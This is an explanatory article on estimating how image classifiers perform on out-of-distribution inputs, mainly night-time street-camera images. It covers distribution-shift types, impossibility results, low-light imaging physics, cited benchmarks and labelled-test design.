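# Estimating how image models behave on inputs unlike their training data

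## What is estimated, and why a normal test score does not give it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to labelled example pictures, then estimate how often it will be right by running it on other labelled pictures that they set aside. The estimate is usually good when the pictures in use resemble the ones the developers collected. But when the camera position, season or lighting changes, someone has to estimate how the classifier will do on kinds of pictures that its developers had few or no examples of. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution (OOD).

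For example, a city might own a classifier that labels crops from street camera frames as "pedestrian", "cyclist", "vehicle" or "none of these". Engineers trained it on daylight photographs, and the city now wants to leave it running after dark.

### What the daylight score measures

The training distribution is the source of the training images, with its particular mix of scenes, cameras and lighting. We write it as p_s(x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label. The classifier's accuracy is the probability that its answer f(x) equals y for a random pair drawn from p_s. Images from this source are called in-distribution (ID) images. The engineers estimate accuracy with a validation set of labelled ID images that they did not use in training. If the classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 validation images right, the estimate is 95%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

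That small error applies to accuracy in use only if the validation images and the images in use are drawn from the same source. At night the images come from a different source, p_t(x, y). The 9,500 right answers still correctly measure daylight accuracy, but they no longer estimate the accuracy the city cares about, and ten times as many daylight images would only shrink the 0.2. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes this point at the outset and adds that accuracy tends to fall under such shifts.

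The classifier also attaches a probability to each label, and its confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. Reading accuracy off the confidences would need no labels at all. It works when the classifier is calibrated, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, define by

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

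When a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But calibration depends on both the classifier and the source of the images, and engineers establish it on labelled daylight images. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on one source are seldom calibrated on a new one. Lu and colleagues observe that confidence usually drops on unfamiliar images. It can fall by less than accuracy does, however, so networks often stay overconfident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which combines five calibration methods applied during training with ten applied afterwards, still starts from the premise that dataset shift is a prominent difficulty.

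### How the source can change

The distribution of labelled images from any source can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes how likely each image is to appear and p(y | x) describes how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. Distribution shift is any difference between the training source and the source in use, and its usual names depend on which factor changes.

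In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the street case as an example, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. The pixels are different at night, but the labelling rule is the same, so a cyclist under a street lamp is still labelled a cyclist.

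In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Suppose the daylight annotators marked any upright silhouette in deep shade as "pedestrian", while the night annotators were told to mark a silhouette as "none of these" unless they could make out a limb. The correct label for the same dark crop then depends on whose rules apply. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a cleaner example from text, in which an article counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

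In subpopulation shift, the images within each group stay the same, but the groups' proportions change. Say 2% of the daylight collection is really dusk, and the classifier is right on 96% of full-daylight crops and 70% of dusk crops. Validation accuracy is then 95.5%. In a northern winter, when dusk makes up 40% of the crops, accuracy falls to 85.6%, although the classifier does no worse on either group. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests on blond men from CelebA, a standard face-photograph benchmark in which most training pictures show blond women or black-haired men.

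A fourth term, label shift, matters for the theory below. It means that the class shares p(y) change while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, there might be fewer cyclists at night, but they would look just as they did at noon. In practice, nightfall involves a mixture of all these shifts.

### Rare is not the same as absent

If one validation image in a thousand shows a night scene, a set of 20,000 contains about 20 night scenes. If the model gets 18 of them right, its estimated accuracy on night scenes is 90%, with a 95% interval from roughly 70% to 97%. This estimate is imprecise, but collecting more images from the same source improves it.

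If no daylight image resembles a night scene, a validation set of daylight images contains no information about accuracy on night scenes, however large it is. The support of an image source is roughly the set of images to which it gives nonzero probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that outside the training source's support, its label distribution p_s(y | x) is undetermined, because any choice is consistent with the source. For a wholly new kind of image, there is therefore no answer to whether the labelling rule has changed since training, and the standard measure of concept shift, an average disagreement between the old and new rules, can take any value. They instead match each training image with nearby target images and compare labels across the pairs. This gives a well-defined quantity, but computing it requires labels from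 both sources.

Inputs that are rare or missing in the training data can still fall within a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues contrast a rare traffic sign that a European car must read, even though it appears in just a handful of training images, with a Chinese sign, which is outside that car's domain. An estimate should cover the rare sign, but for the Chinese sign the safety engineer needs a way to detect that the car has left its domain. Night streets became part of the classifier's domain when the city decided to run it after dark, regardless of what the training set contained.

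### Three different quantities

"How well does it work at night?" can ask for any of three numbers.

Accuracy over a condition is the share of right answers among all crops from that condition, such as wet roads without street lamps. Yu and colleagues define the estimation task as using labelled validation images and unlabelled OOD images to predict a fixed model's accuracy on the OOD images, or at least to compute a score that rises and falls with it. Only a few methods give the accuracy itself. A score that only tracks accuracy can rank conditions or models, but converting it into a percentage requires some labelled results.

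The chance that a given answer is right applies to a single crop, at the moment when the system must either act on the answer or pass it to a person. Average accuracy does not give this chance. A classifier that is 90% accurate at night could have a 10% risk of error on every crop, or it could always miss pedestrians in dark clothing and get every other crop right.

A very rare failure, such as the classifier missing a person lying in the road, might have a probability of one in a million per crop. A test of 10,000 night crops would then have about a 99% chance of containing no such failure, but a camera that processes 100,000 crops a night would encounter one every ten nights on average. The city can learn almost nothing about this probability from a rise in night accuracy from 94% to 95%.

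### Two worlds with the same data

No procedure can, in general, compute a model's accuracy on night images from labelled daylight images and unlabelled night images. This would be the most attractive way to get night accuracy, because unlabelled night images cost almost nothing.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 image crops taken at night. In 600 of them a lamp lights the scene, and the classifier gets 570 of those right. The other 400 show a kind of dark upright shape at the kerb that never occurs in the daylight set, and the classifier labels every one "pedestrian". In world A the shapes are people waiting to cross, and night accuracy is 97%. In world B they are posts and parking meters, and night accuracy is 57%. The labelled daylight images and the night images are identical in both worlds.

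An accuracy estimator, a procedure that turns these data into a predicted accuracy, receives identical inputs in the two worlds and so returns the same number. That number is wrong by at least 20 percentage points in at least one of them (77% is wrong by 20 in both). Adding randomness to the procedure doesn't help, because the distribution of answers would still be the same in both worlds. A million more unlabelled crops would give a very precise estimate of the proportion of dark shapes but wouldn't show what the shapes are. Labels for twenty of the shapes, from a thermal camera or a person on the pavement, would be enough to show which world is the real one.

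Assuming covariate shift, meaning that the labelling rule has not changed, does not help the estimator. The dark shapes never appear by day, so no daylight label conflicts with either world, and the assumption holds in both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses the same kind of ambiguity to prove a result about learning, where an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and must output a classifier for the target. In one construction, the source examples sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and the target examples at the even multiples. Two candidate labelling rules agree on all the odd points, but on the even points one labels every example 1 and the other labels every example 0. Any classifier's target error rates under the two rules add up to exactly 1, so it is wrong on at least half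 of the target under one of them. So for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the algorithm has a probability of at least one half of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the target. The source and target distributions here are almost the same by the theory's distance measure, so a close resemblance between old and new images does not guarantee a good classifier either. Earlier results cited in the paper show that closeness is enough if some classifier in the family under consideration also has low error on both distributions, but nobody can confirm that such a classifier exists without target labels.

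A later paper by Ben-David and Urner, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, gives a slightly more favourable result for unlabelled data. Under very strong assumptions, unlabelled target examples can provide most of the information needed, but the number of examples required grows without limit as the space of possible inputs grows, and that space is enormous for photographs.

Garg and colleagues extended the argument from learning a classifier to estimating its accuracy. They prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is determined if and only if the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images together fix a unique p_t(y | x). If p_t(y | x) is unique, the accuracy follows directly. If two versions of it fit the data, one can build a classifier that, wherever they differ, picks a label that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its error is then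 strictly higher under the first version, and the data cannot show which version is correct. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the night images.

The word "arbitrary" matters because assumptions about the classifier can replace assumptions about the shift, provided there are grounds for them. For example, a classifier that tossed a coin between "pedestrian" and "none of these" on each dark shape would score about 77% in both worlds, so we could know its accuracy without knowing what the shapes are.

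The ambiguity can arise even when no conditions are absent. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves in which the same data yield one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. A similar example is a classifier that labels crops of street images "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" using only whether the shape is upright. By day, half the crops show pedestrians, and 90% of pedestrians and 30% of everything else look upright. The classifier labels every upright shape "pedestrian" and is right 80% of the time. At night, the share of upright shapes falls from 60% to 36%. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given shape is a pedestrian stays the same, so the classifier is still right on 75% of upright shapes and 87.5% of the others, and its night accuracy is 83%. Under label shift, each class looks the same as before but pedestrians are scarcer.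 They must then make up 10% of crops, and accuracy is 72%. The unlabelled night images fit both explanations, so they cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell.

These are worst-case results, and natural shifts are not chosen to fool classifiers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that label-free methods need not fail on every shift. Their result concerns prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several plausible labels and should include the right one at a stated rate for every class. When two worlds are indistinguishable without labels, a label-free rule can meet that rate in both only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them. In the street example, this is like reporting "between 57% and 97%", which is honest but of little use. Labelled target images can resolve the ambiguity.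 They show that with K classes, the number needed per class to locate each class's cut-off to within a tolerance ε is proportional to log K / ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels.

### What each method has to assume

Any estimate of night accuracy made without night labels therefore depends partly on an assumption. The assumption is most explicit in reweighting, which multiplies each daylight error by p_t(x)/p_s(x) so that errors on images more common at night than by day count for more. Under covariate shift, the weighted average equals the night error rate. This requires every kind of night image to occur by day as well, because an image that never occurs by day cannot be reweighted. Other methods use the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues count the night images above a confidence threshold set on daylight data, and Lu and colleagues measure a distance between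 the model's night outputs and daylight labels.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Labelled test in the condition | The labelled night images are a fair sample of those in use, and the labels are right |
| Daylight errors reweighted by image | An image's right label is the same by night, and every kind of night image also occurs by day |
| Daylight errors reweighted by class | Each class looks the same by night; only the class shares change |
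| Average confidence | Calibration carries over from day to night |
| Confidence threshold from daylight data | The share of night images above the threshold equals the share of right answers |
| Distance between outputs and daylight labels | Covariate shift, an unchanged mix of labels, and outputs whose calibration holds up at night |
| Prediction from other models or other shifts | The pattern seen there also holds for this model at night |
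| Accept-or-reject score for single images | The score still separates right answers from wrong ones at night |
| Extrapolation to very rare failures | The pattern among failures common enough to observe continues into the range nobody has observed |

Neither form of reweighting works when the daylight set contains no night images, because there are none to reweight and because pedestrians look different in the dark. The assumptions about confidence and about other models could still hold, but checking them requires labelling some night images.

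## Why models trained on daylight photographs do worse at night

To judge whether an assumption such as "calibration carries over from day to night" is plausible, we need to know how darkness affects a picture and the network that processes it. At night, there is less light, and its direction and colour are different. The camera adjusts its settings in response, and the network then applies filters learned from daylight photographs.

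### From the lamp to the pixel

The light that reaches a camera from a surface depends on both the light source and the material. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, describe this with the Kubelka-Munk model of reflection:

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) · [(1 − ρ(x))² · R(λ, x) + ρ(x)]

Here e is the spectrum of the light source, R is the proportion of light that the material reflects at wavelength λ, and ρ is the proportion that bounces off the surface as off a mirror, without taking on the material's colour. E is the light that travels from point x towards the camera. For a matte surface ρ is zero, and the formula reduces to E = e · R. A red jacket has the same R at noon and at midnight, but e changes, and the camera records only the product of the two.

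If night only divided the light e by the same number everywhere, the damage would be easy to repair. Suppose a coat reflects twice as much light as the wall behind it, and their raw pixel values by day are 100 and 50. At a twenty-fifth of the light, the values are 4 and 2. The difference has shrunk from 50 to 2, but the coat is still twice as bright as the wall, and multiplying every pixel value by 25 would restore the original picture.

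The sun lights pedestrians 10 and 40 metres away equally, but at night a headlamp gives the farther one about a sixteenth of the light. Some lamps also remove colour. A low-pressure sodium street lamp emits almost only yellow light, so surfaces under it reflect almost no other colour, whatever their reflectance. A red jacket and a green one then differ only in brightness, and no later processing can recover their hues. Wet asphalt reflects strongly at shallow angles, so the road shows long streaks in the colour of the lamps.

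Glare from an oncoming headlamp saturates the pixels it falls on, and scattering inside the lens spreads some of the light over neighbouring pixels. If this adds 20 to both the coat and the wall, their values rise from 4 and 2 to 24 and 22. The coat is now only 9% brighter than the wall, and multiplying both values does not change that.

Darkness also changes how much a person stands out from the background. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) compared how well a detector found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The detector did better on the lighter-skinned group by day, by about the same margin as over the whole validation set, but better on the darker-skinned group at night. A difference between groups measured by day may therefore change or even reverse after dark.

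### Noise and camera processing

The number of photons that hit a pixel during an exposure varies at random. If the expected number is N, the standard deviation is √N. By day, a pixel showing a coat might collect 10,000 photons and a pixel showing a wall 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is about 15 times its standard deviation, which is √18,000, or about 134. If the same scene at night has a thousandth of the light and the camera keeps its shutter open thirty times as long, the counts are 300 and 240, and the difference of 60 is only 2.6 times its standard deviation. Electronic noise in the sensor lowers this ratio somewhat further. The camera can amplify the signal to brighten the picture, but this amplifies the noise equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

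Longer exposures also blur anything that moves. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second can keep its shutter open for at most a thirtieth of a second. In that time, a cyclist crossing the view at 5 metres a second travels 17 centimetres. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of image recognition under poor visibility, gives the geometry of a typical fixed street camera. With that geometry, the blur would be about 31 pixels wide for a cyclist 5.4 metres away and 7 pixels wide at 23 metres.

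The camera then processes what it has recorded. Manufacturers of commercial night-vision cameras keep their pipelines secret, so Yee and colleagues had to imitate one. They adjust the gain, normalise the colours, remove noise, raise local contrast and compress the range of brightness. Because each manufacturer has its own pipeline, two cameras on the same corner can produce quite different pictures of the same dark street. Removing noise by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the random variation to a quarter, but it also wipes out details narrower than the block, such as the spokes of a wheel or the gap between an arm and a body.

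### What happens inside the network

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter multiplies the values under it by fitted weights and adds the products. Many networks then standardise each filter's response using an average and a spread recorded during training, and then set negative results to zero.

Suppose a filter's responses to daylight images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A strong edge gives a response of 9, which standardises to 2 and passes to the next layer. At a tenth of the light, the same edge gives 0.9, which standardises to about −2 and becomes zero. The edge is still in the picture, but this filter no longer passes it on. The next layer's own daylight averages no longer fit its input either.

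Lengyel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer convolutional network) on computer-rendered images of objects from ten classes, with 1,000 images per class, all under normal light. They then tested it under lights of other strengths and colours. Darker test images produced the same shift in the average activations of every layer, and accuracy fell quickly as the lighting became less like that in training. Because the researchers controlled the light, the experiment is good evidence that lighting alone can cause the failure.

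Their remedy adds a layer in front of the network that replaces the image with a map of its edges, dividing the size of each brightness step by the local brightness. They call this version W, after the quantity W_x = E_x / E, where E is the brightness and E_x is its change from one point to the next. For the coat and the wall, the step divided by the average brightness is 2/3 both by day (50/75) and at night. Of the five edge detectors they tried, W gave the smallest shift in activations and the most stable accuracy. Three of the others are also unaffected by shadows and shading, but they miss edges without much colour and seem to amplify noise in dark areas. W assumes a single, uniform light source and matte surfaces. With glare, the same calculation gives 2/23, so the edge nearly disappears.

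Even when a network's features still activate at night, they may no longer indicate the same class. A network learns whatever cues separate the classes in its training images, and some of those cues depend on daylight. Hulkund, Fusi and colleagues (2022) found a likely example in *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport*. They took daytime photographs of ten kinds of object, replaced the bicycles in the test set with bicycles photographed at night, and paired training images with test images to minimize the total dissimilarity across all pairs. The night bicycles matched daytime motorcycles more closely than they matched daytime bicycles. They suggest the reason is that bicycles look darker at night, as motorcycles do by day. They call their results preliminary, and a match between images is not a classification error, but a classifier that relied partly on darkness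 to tell motorcycles from bicycles would mistake night bicycles for motorcycles.

### The CODaN experiment

Hulkund and colleagues used photographs from CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night), which Lengyel and colleagues built to test whether their results on rendered objects held for real pictures. The dataset has ten classes of everyday object. For each class, it has 1,000 daylight images for training, another 50 for validation, and two test sets of 300 images, one taken by day and one at night.

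A ResNet-18 was trained on the daylight images with randomly varied brightness, contrast and colours, a common way to make a network less sensitive to lighting. Averaged over three runs, it scored 80.4% by day and 48.3% at night. Guessing would give 10%. With the W layer in front, the same network scored 81.5% by day and 59.7% at night.

| Network | Day accuracy | Night accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 48.3% |
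| ResNet-18 with W | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-18, no random colour changes in training | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| ResNet-18 with W, no random colour changes in training | 79.7% | 53.6% |

The day scores in the table are within 2.5 points of each other, while the night scores differ by almost 24. Someone choosing a network by its day score would have had little reason to avoid the one that fails on nearly two thirds of the night images.

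Rescaling each image to a standard brightness range gave about 63% by day and 42% at night, worse than leaving the image alone. This fits the physics above, since rescaling does not remove uneven lamplight, noise or glare.

CODaN can't be used to determine how much of the 32-point drop is due to darkness. Lengyel and colleagues assembled it from three existing collections: ImageNet, COCO and ExDark, which specialises in low-light photographs. Different people gathered these collections for different purposes, so the night images may also differ in the size of the object, how much of it is hidden, its surroundings and the camera used. Accuracy might also have been below 80% on daylight images with the same framing as the night ones.

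W, which cancels uniform changes in brightness, raised night accuracy by 11 points and barely affected the day score, so at least part of the drop probably comes from lighting. But W also removes colour and turns the picture into edges, which could hide other differences between the collections. The experiment does not separate the causes of the remaining 22-point gap.

A place-recognition test in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of light. The Gardens Point images show the same places by day and at night, and one version of the test keeps the viewpoint fixed. The score is how often the first photograph retrieved is the correct match. Features from a network trained on ImageNet scored 68%, and adding W raised this to 91%, a gain that differences in subject or framing cannot explain. After further training on matching photographs of places, the network scored 96% without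 W and 97% with it, so much of the weakness at night came from the features and was avoidable.

Training on night images can improve performance at night more than W does. Lengyel and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes, using 2,975 daytime images, and tested it on 50 night images. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, was 34.1%. W raised the score to 41.6%, and the best method they cite that also trained on night images reached 49.4%.

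### Drift towards a constant answer

If the activations at night are unlike those the network produced in training, its answers could in principle be anything. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more order than that. As images become less like the training set, a network's outputs tend to move towards one constant output. This is often close to the best output for a network that cannot see its input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

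f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, y_i)

L is the loss used in training, and y_1 to y_N are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, f* is the share of each class among the training labels. Suppose the training crops for the city's street classifier were 45% pedestrians, 30% vehicles, 10% cyclists and 15% none of these. On very unfamiliar crops, its output would drift towards those four proportions whatever the crop shows, so its top answer would tend towards "pedestrian" at 45% confidence.

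Each layer computes Wφ + b, where W is the layer's weight matrix, φ is the signal from the previous layer and b is a fixed offset. Training tends to leave W responsive to a small number of directions, those along which signals from training images lie. The signal from an unfamiliar image lies partly outside these directions, so Wφ is smaller. The shrinkage grows from layer to layer, and near the end of the network the offsets, which are the same for every image, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues checked this last step by setting the signal to zero at a late layer and computing the output from the offsets alone, which was close to f*.

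The shrinkage appeared on rotated handwritten digits and on small photographs with added noise, and a larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends when tested on sketches and artistic renditions. A mathematical analysis of a simplified class of networks showed that, when these networks are deep and wide, training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction. If an image's signal misses that direction at even one layer, the final output is small.

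To test how general the drift toward f* is, they compared training and test sets from eight datasets, seven of images and one of written product reviews. For each pair, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, which gave a score from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). Outputs tended to be closer to f* when the score was higher, across three loss functions and several kinds of network. None of the datasets pairs day with night photographs, so applying the result to night scenes is an extrapolation.

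The exceptions matter especially for night images. When Kang and colleagues deliberately altered digits to fool the network, the signal grew and the outputs moved away from f*. The same happened in a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph when the faces were corrupted by impulse noise, which alters scattered pixels and is not designed to fool the network. The noise raised the estimated age, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant. Night photographs contain both blur and noise, though the noise is mostly of a different kind, so it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. The researchers say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

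The measurement also has limits, because a test set can be easy to tell apart from the training set and still be easy to classify, for example if it contains only one familiar type of training image. Comparing distances to f* also requires test sets with similar proportions of each class.

Drift towards f* makes a classifier less confident, but it does not make it calibrated. If the street classifier answered "pedestrian" with 45% confidence for every dark crop and only 10% of the dark crops showed pedestrians, its accuracy would be 10% and its confidence 35 points too high. In this extreme case, confidence would match accuracy only if the most common training class were as common at night as in the training data.

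The effect of the drift also depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues used a ten-class game in which a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining to answer scores 0. Always naming the same class would score −3.5 on average, so for a network trained to predict the points, the constant solution is to decline. This network declined more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never a correct label in its training.

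### Tests in which night made little difference

In some tests, models do no worse at night. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of naturally occurring distribution shifts, reports an experiment on BDD100K in which about half of the training images showed daytime scenes. The model scored slightly higher on non-daytime test images than on a validation set with a mix of both. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, the model must have done slightly worse on the daytime images than on the others. Two earlier studies had found the opposite.

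The most likely reason is that this model's training data included thousands of dark scenes, so its filters and stored averages already accounted for them. The result is therefore poor evidence about the city's classifier, which was trained on none. It does suggest that ordinary driving scenes at night contain enough information for the task, and that much of the drop in performance in daylight-trained models comes from the mismatch between training and use.

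Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to conflict on whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, do worse at night. For SynDORBench, Yee and colleagues rendered one person in a desert, an open field or a wharf, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from the camera, and asked each model whether a person was visible. Averaged over the three distances, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89.5% by day to 64.3% at night, and InternVL3-8B's fell from 92.8% to 68.4%. For *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could guide robots and people with disabilities past obstacles, and four of their seven models did better at night than by day. Two models were tested in both benchmarks.

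| Model | SynDORBench, day | SynDORBench, night | VLAN, day | VLAN, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.3% | 39.8% | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 0.335 | 0.347 |

The VLAN figures run from 0 to 1 and combine the success rates for five types of user. Since the models are the same, the disagreement must come from the tests.

One difference between SynDORBench and VLAN is how much the task depends on seeing. A model in SynDORBench has only the picture to go on. For the two robot users in VLAN, the model also receives the target location and the first two movements, and continuing towards the target is often enough. Darkness can do little harm when success doesn't depend on recognising the obstacle, and on 71% of the test routes the drone needs no avoiding action. Hu and colleagues also checked whether each model had named the obstacle correctly on the routes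 it completed. InternVL3.5-8B, which had the best overall score, completed 37.6% of all routes while misnaming the obstacle and 26.5% while naming it correctly.

VLAN's scenes are probably also brighter than those in SynDORBench's midnight setting, which represents extreme low light. Hu and colleagues reconstructed VLAN's scenes in three dimensions from video, which is difficult unless a good deal of detail is visible.

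The VLAN scores are also too imprecise to show a moderate effect of night. The test set has 100 scenes. If they follow the proportions of the full collection, about 47 are in daylight, 25 at night and 13 at dusk. Each model ran once, and the scores have no error bars. The best daytime score is 0.433, which leaves less room to fall than 98% does. All seven models did worse at dusk than by day, and five scored lowest at dusk, although dusk is brighter than night. With so few scenes, the low dusk scores could easily reflect which routes were filmed then.

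SynDORBench has problems too. Every daytime image appears to contain a visible person, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% by day. Gemma-3-4b may answer "yes" almost every time. It scored almost 100% by day and had the best night accuracy, 86%, but its night macro-F1, which weighs "yes" and "no" cases equally, was 0.52. A model that always gives the same answer cannot score above 0.5 on that measure, and no model averaged above 0.71 on it at night. The correct answers for the night images are also estimates. People labelled 2,000 images by whether they could see the person, and a program trained on their judgements labelled the rest. It agreed with people about 90% of the time in validation. Models therefore lose few marks for missing a person no human could see, but the labels contain enough errors that differences of a few points at night mean little.

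The drop for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is far too large for label errors to explain. In SynDORBench, Yee and colleagues applied simulated night-vision processing to the night images, and the model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 64.4%. The processing added no light to the scene, so the dark images must have contained information that the model was failing to use. The same processing lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 78.7% to 74.7%, so a change of camera software can help one model and harm another on the same scene.

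The models in these two lighting comparisons all have about 11 billion parameters or fewer, so the scores may not carry over to the largest current systems. It is also unclear how many night photographs their training data included. Engineers can check the training set of the city's classifier and confirm that it has no night photographs, but when a model is trained on a vast and often undisclosed collection of images, a tester usually cannot tell whether a photograph of a dark street is out-of-distribution or merely difficult.

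## Choosing the conditions and testing them with labelled images

The most direct way to learn how well a model performs on night images is to label some and count its errors. The engineers first have to decide which night images to collect, check how far the training data already cover them, and work out how many they need.

### Listing the conditions

The list of conditions starts from where and when the city will use the classifier. The physics of night images suggests varying the amount of light, the type of lamp, whether the road is wet or dry, oncoming headlamps, and the person's distance and speed. Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *2PCNet* that glare and noise easily overwhelm small objects in night scenes, so an object's size in pixels belongs on the list too.

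Four light levels, three types of lamp, two road surfaces, three distances and the presence or absence of glare make 144 combinations, too many to test one by one. The engineers can merge combinations that they have no reason to think differ, but they should keep a combination separate if it is common on the city's streets or is one of those where a miss would do most harm. Each remaining condition needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, such as "wet road, no street lamp within 30 metres" rather than "poor visibility". The engineers can then check for missing conditions by sorting 200 random crops from the night cameras into the listed ones. If 20 crops fit none of them, the list misses about a tenth of the crops the classifier will receive.

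### Counting the training images in each condition

Metadata is the quickest way to count the images taken under each condition. The time and place of a photograph determine the height of the sun, and many cameras also record the exposure. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) divided the driving scenes of BDD100K into day and night using metadata or a classifier.

Engineers can use brightness in place of missing labels if they account for the camera's adjustments. Suppose a day frame and a night frame have the same average brightness, but the camera exposed the day frame for 1/1000 of a second and the night frame for 1/30 of a second with 16 times the amplification. If the lens opening was the same, the night scene had about 1/530 as much light.

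Some conditions, such as a person half hidden behind a parked van, have no metadata and no simple measurement. For these, the engineers can run a few hundred unlabelled crops showing the condition through a network, take the feature vector from a late layer, and find the closest training images. The distances should be compared with those for validation images. If 95% of validation images have a training image within some distance but only 10% of the new crops do, the condition is probably rare or absent in the training data. Someone should also look at the matched images, because images with similar features can show different things. In the experiment by Hulkund and colleagues, bicycles at night matched motorcycles by day.

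Going from no training images of a condition to a few matters more than going from a few to many. Xu trained a small object detector, YOLOv5s, on five sets of 40,000 driving scenes with different shares of night scenes, and tested every version on night scenes only. The score is mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. It was 31.8% with no night scenes in training, 41.9% with 5,000 and 45.5% with 20,000, so the first 5,000 brought about three quarters of the total gain. Xu trained each version with only one random seed, so the small differences between the larger shares are uncertain, but a gain of 10 points is unlikely to be due to the seed.

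### Testing whether two sets of images differ

Counts depend on someone having named the right conditions. A two-sample test needs no names: it compares two sets of images and estimates how surprising their difference would be if both came from one source. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random images from the first set, y and y′ are random images from the second, and k measures how similar two images are. MMD² is large when images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble those from the other set. In a simple example, k is 1 when two images are both bright or both dark, and 0 otherwise. If 90% of the training images and 5% of the new images are bright, MMD² is 0.85² + 0.85², or about 1.45. If both sets had the same share of bright images, MMD² would be 0.

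The tester checks whether an MMD² value is larger than chance would produce by pooling the images, randomly splitting them into two groups many times, and recomputing MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as large as the original value.

Xu reduced each image to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most. Xu then ran the MMD test on 1,000 images from each set and averaged the p-values over 30 repetitions. The average was 0.03 for daytime training scenes against night scenes. That is surprisingly weak for sets that anyone could tell apart at a glance, so the reduction probably discarded much of the difference. After Xu added artificial night scenes to the training set, the average rose to 0.15, which Xu interprets as a sign that the sets had become more alike. But a p-value above 0.05 shows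 only that this test did not detect a difference, and a test that barely separates day from night will miss many smaller differences.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two sets are equivalent rather than whether they differ. It first measures how much MMD² varies between random splits of a single set, and takes the 95th percentile as a tolerance. It calls two sets equivalent only if the upper confidence bound on their MMD² falls below that tolerance. Having too few images therefore makes it harder to claim equivalence, which is the safer way to err. The city could use this test to check that the night crops it sends for labelling resemble the whole stream from its cameras.

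A large difference does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, as with the score that Kang and colleagues used to tell datasets apart. For example, a date printed in the corner of every frame would be enough to produce a large difference.

### When the training images come from the whole web

The audit assumes that the engineers can look at the training data. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness, consists of ImageNet validation images with added noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage. These corruptions were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, for the names of the same corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C either because it can handle unfamiliar images or because it has already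 seen many like them. Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data for such images.

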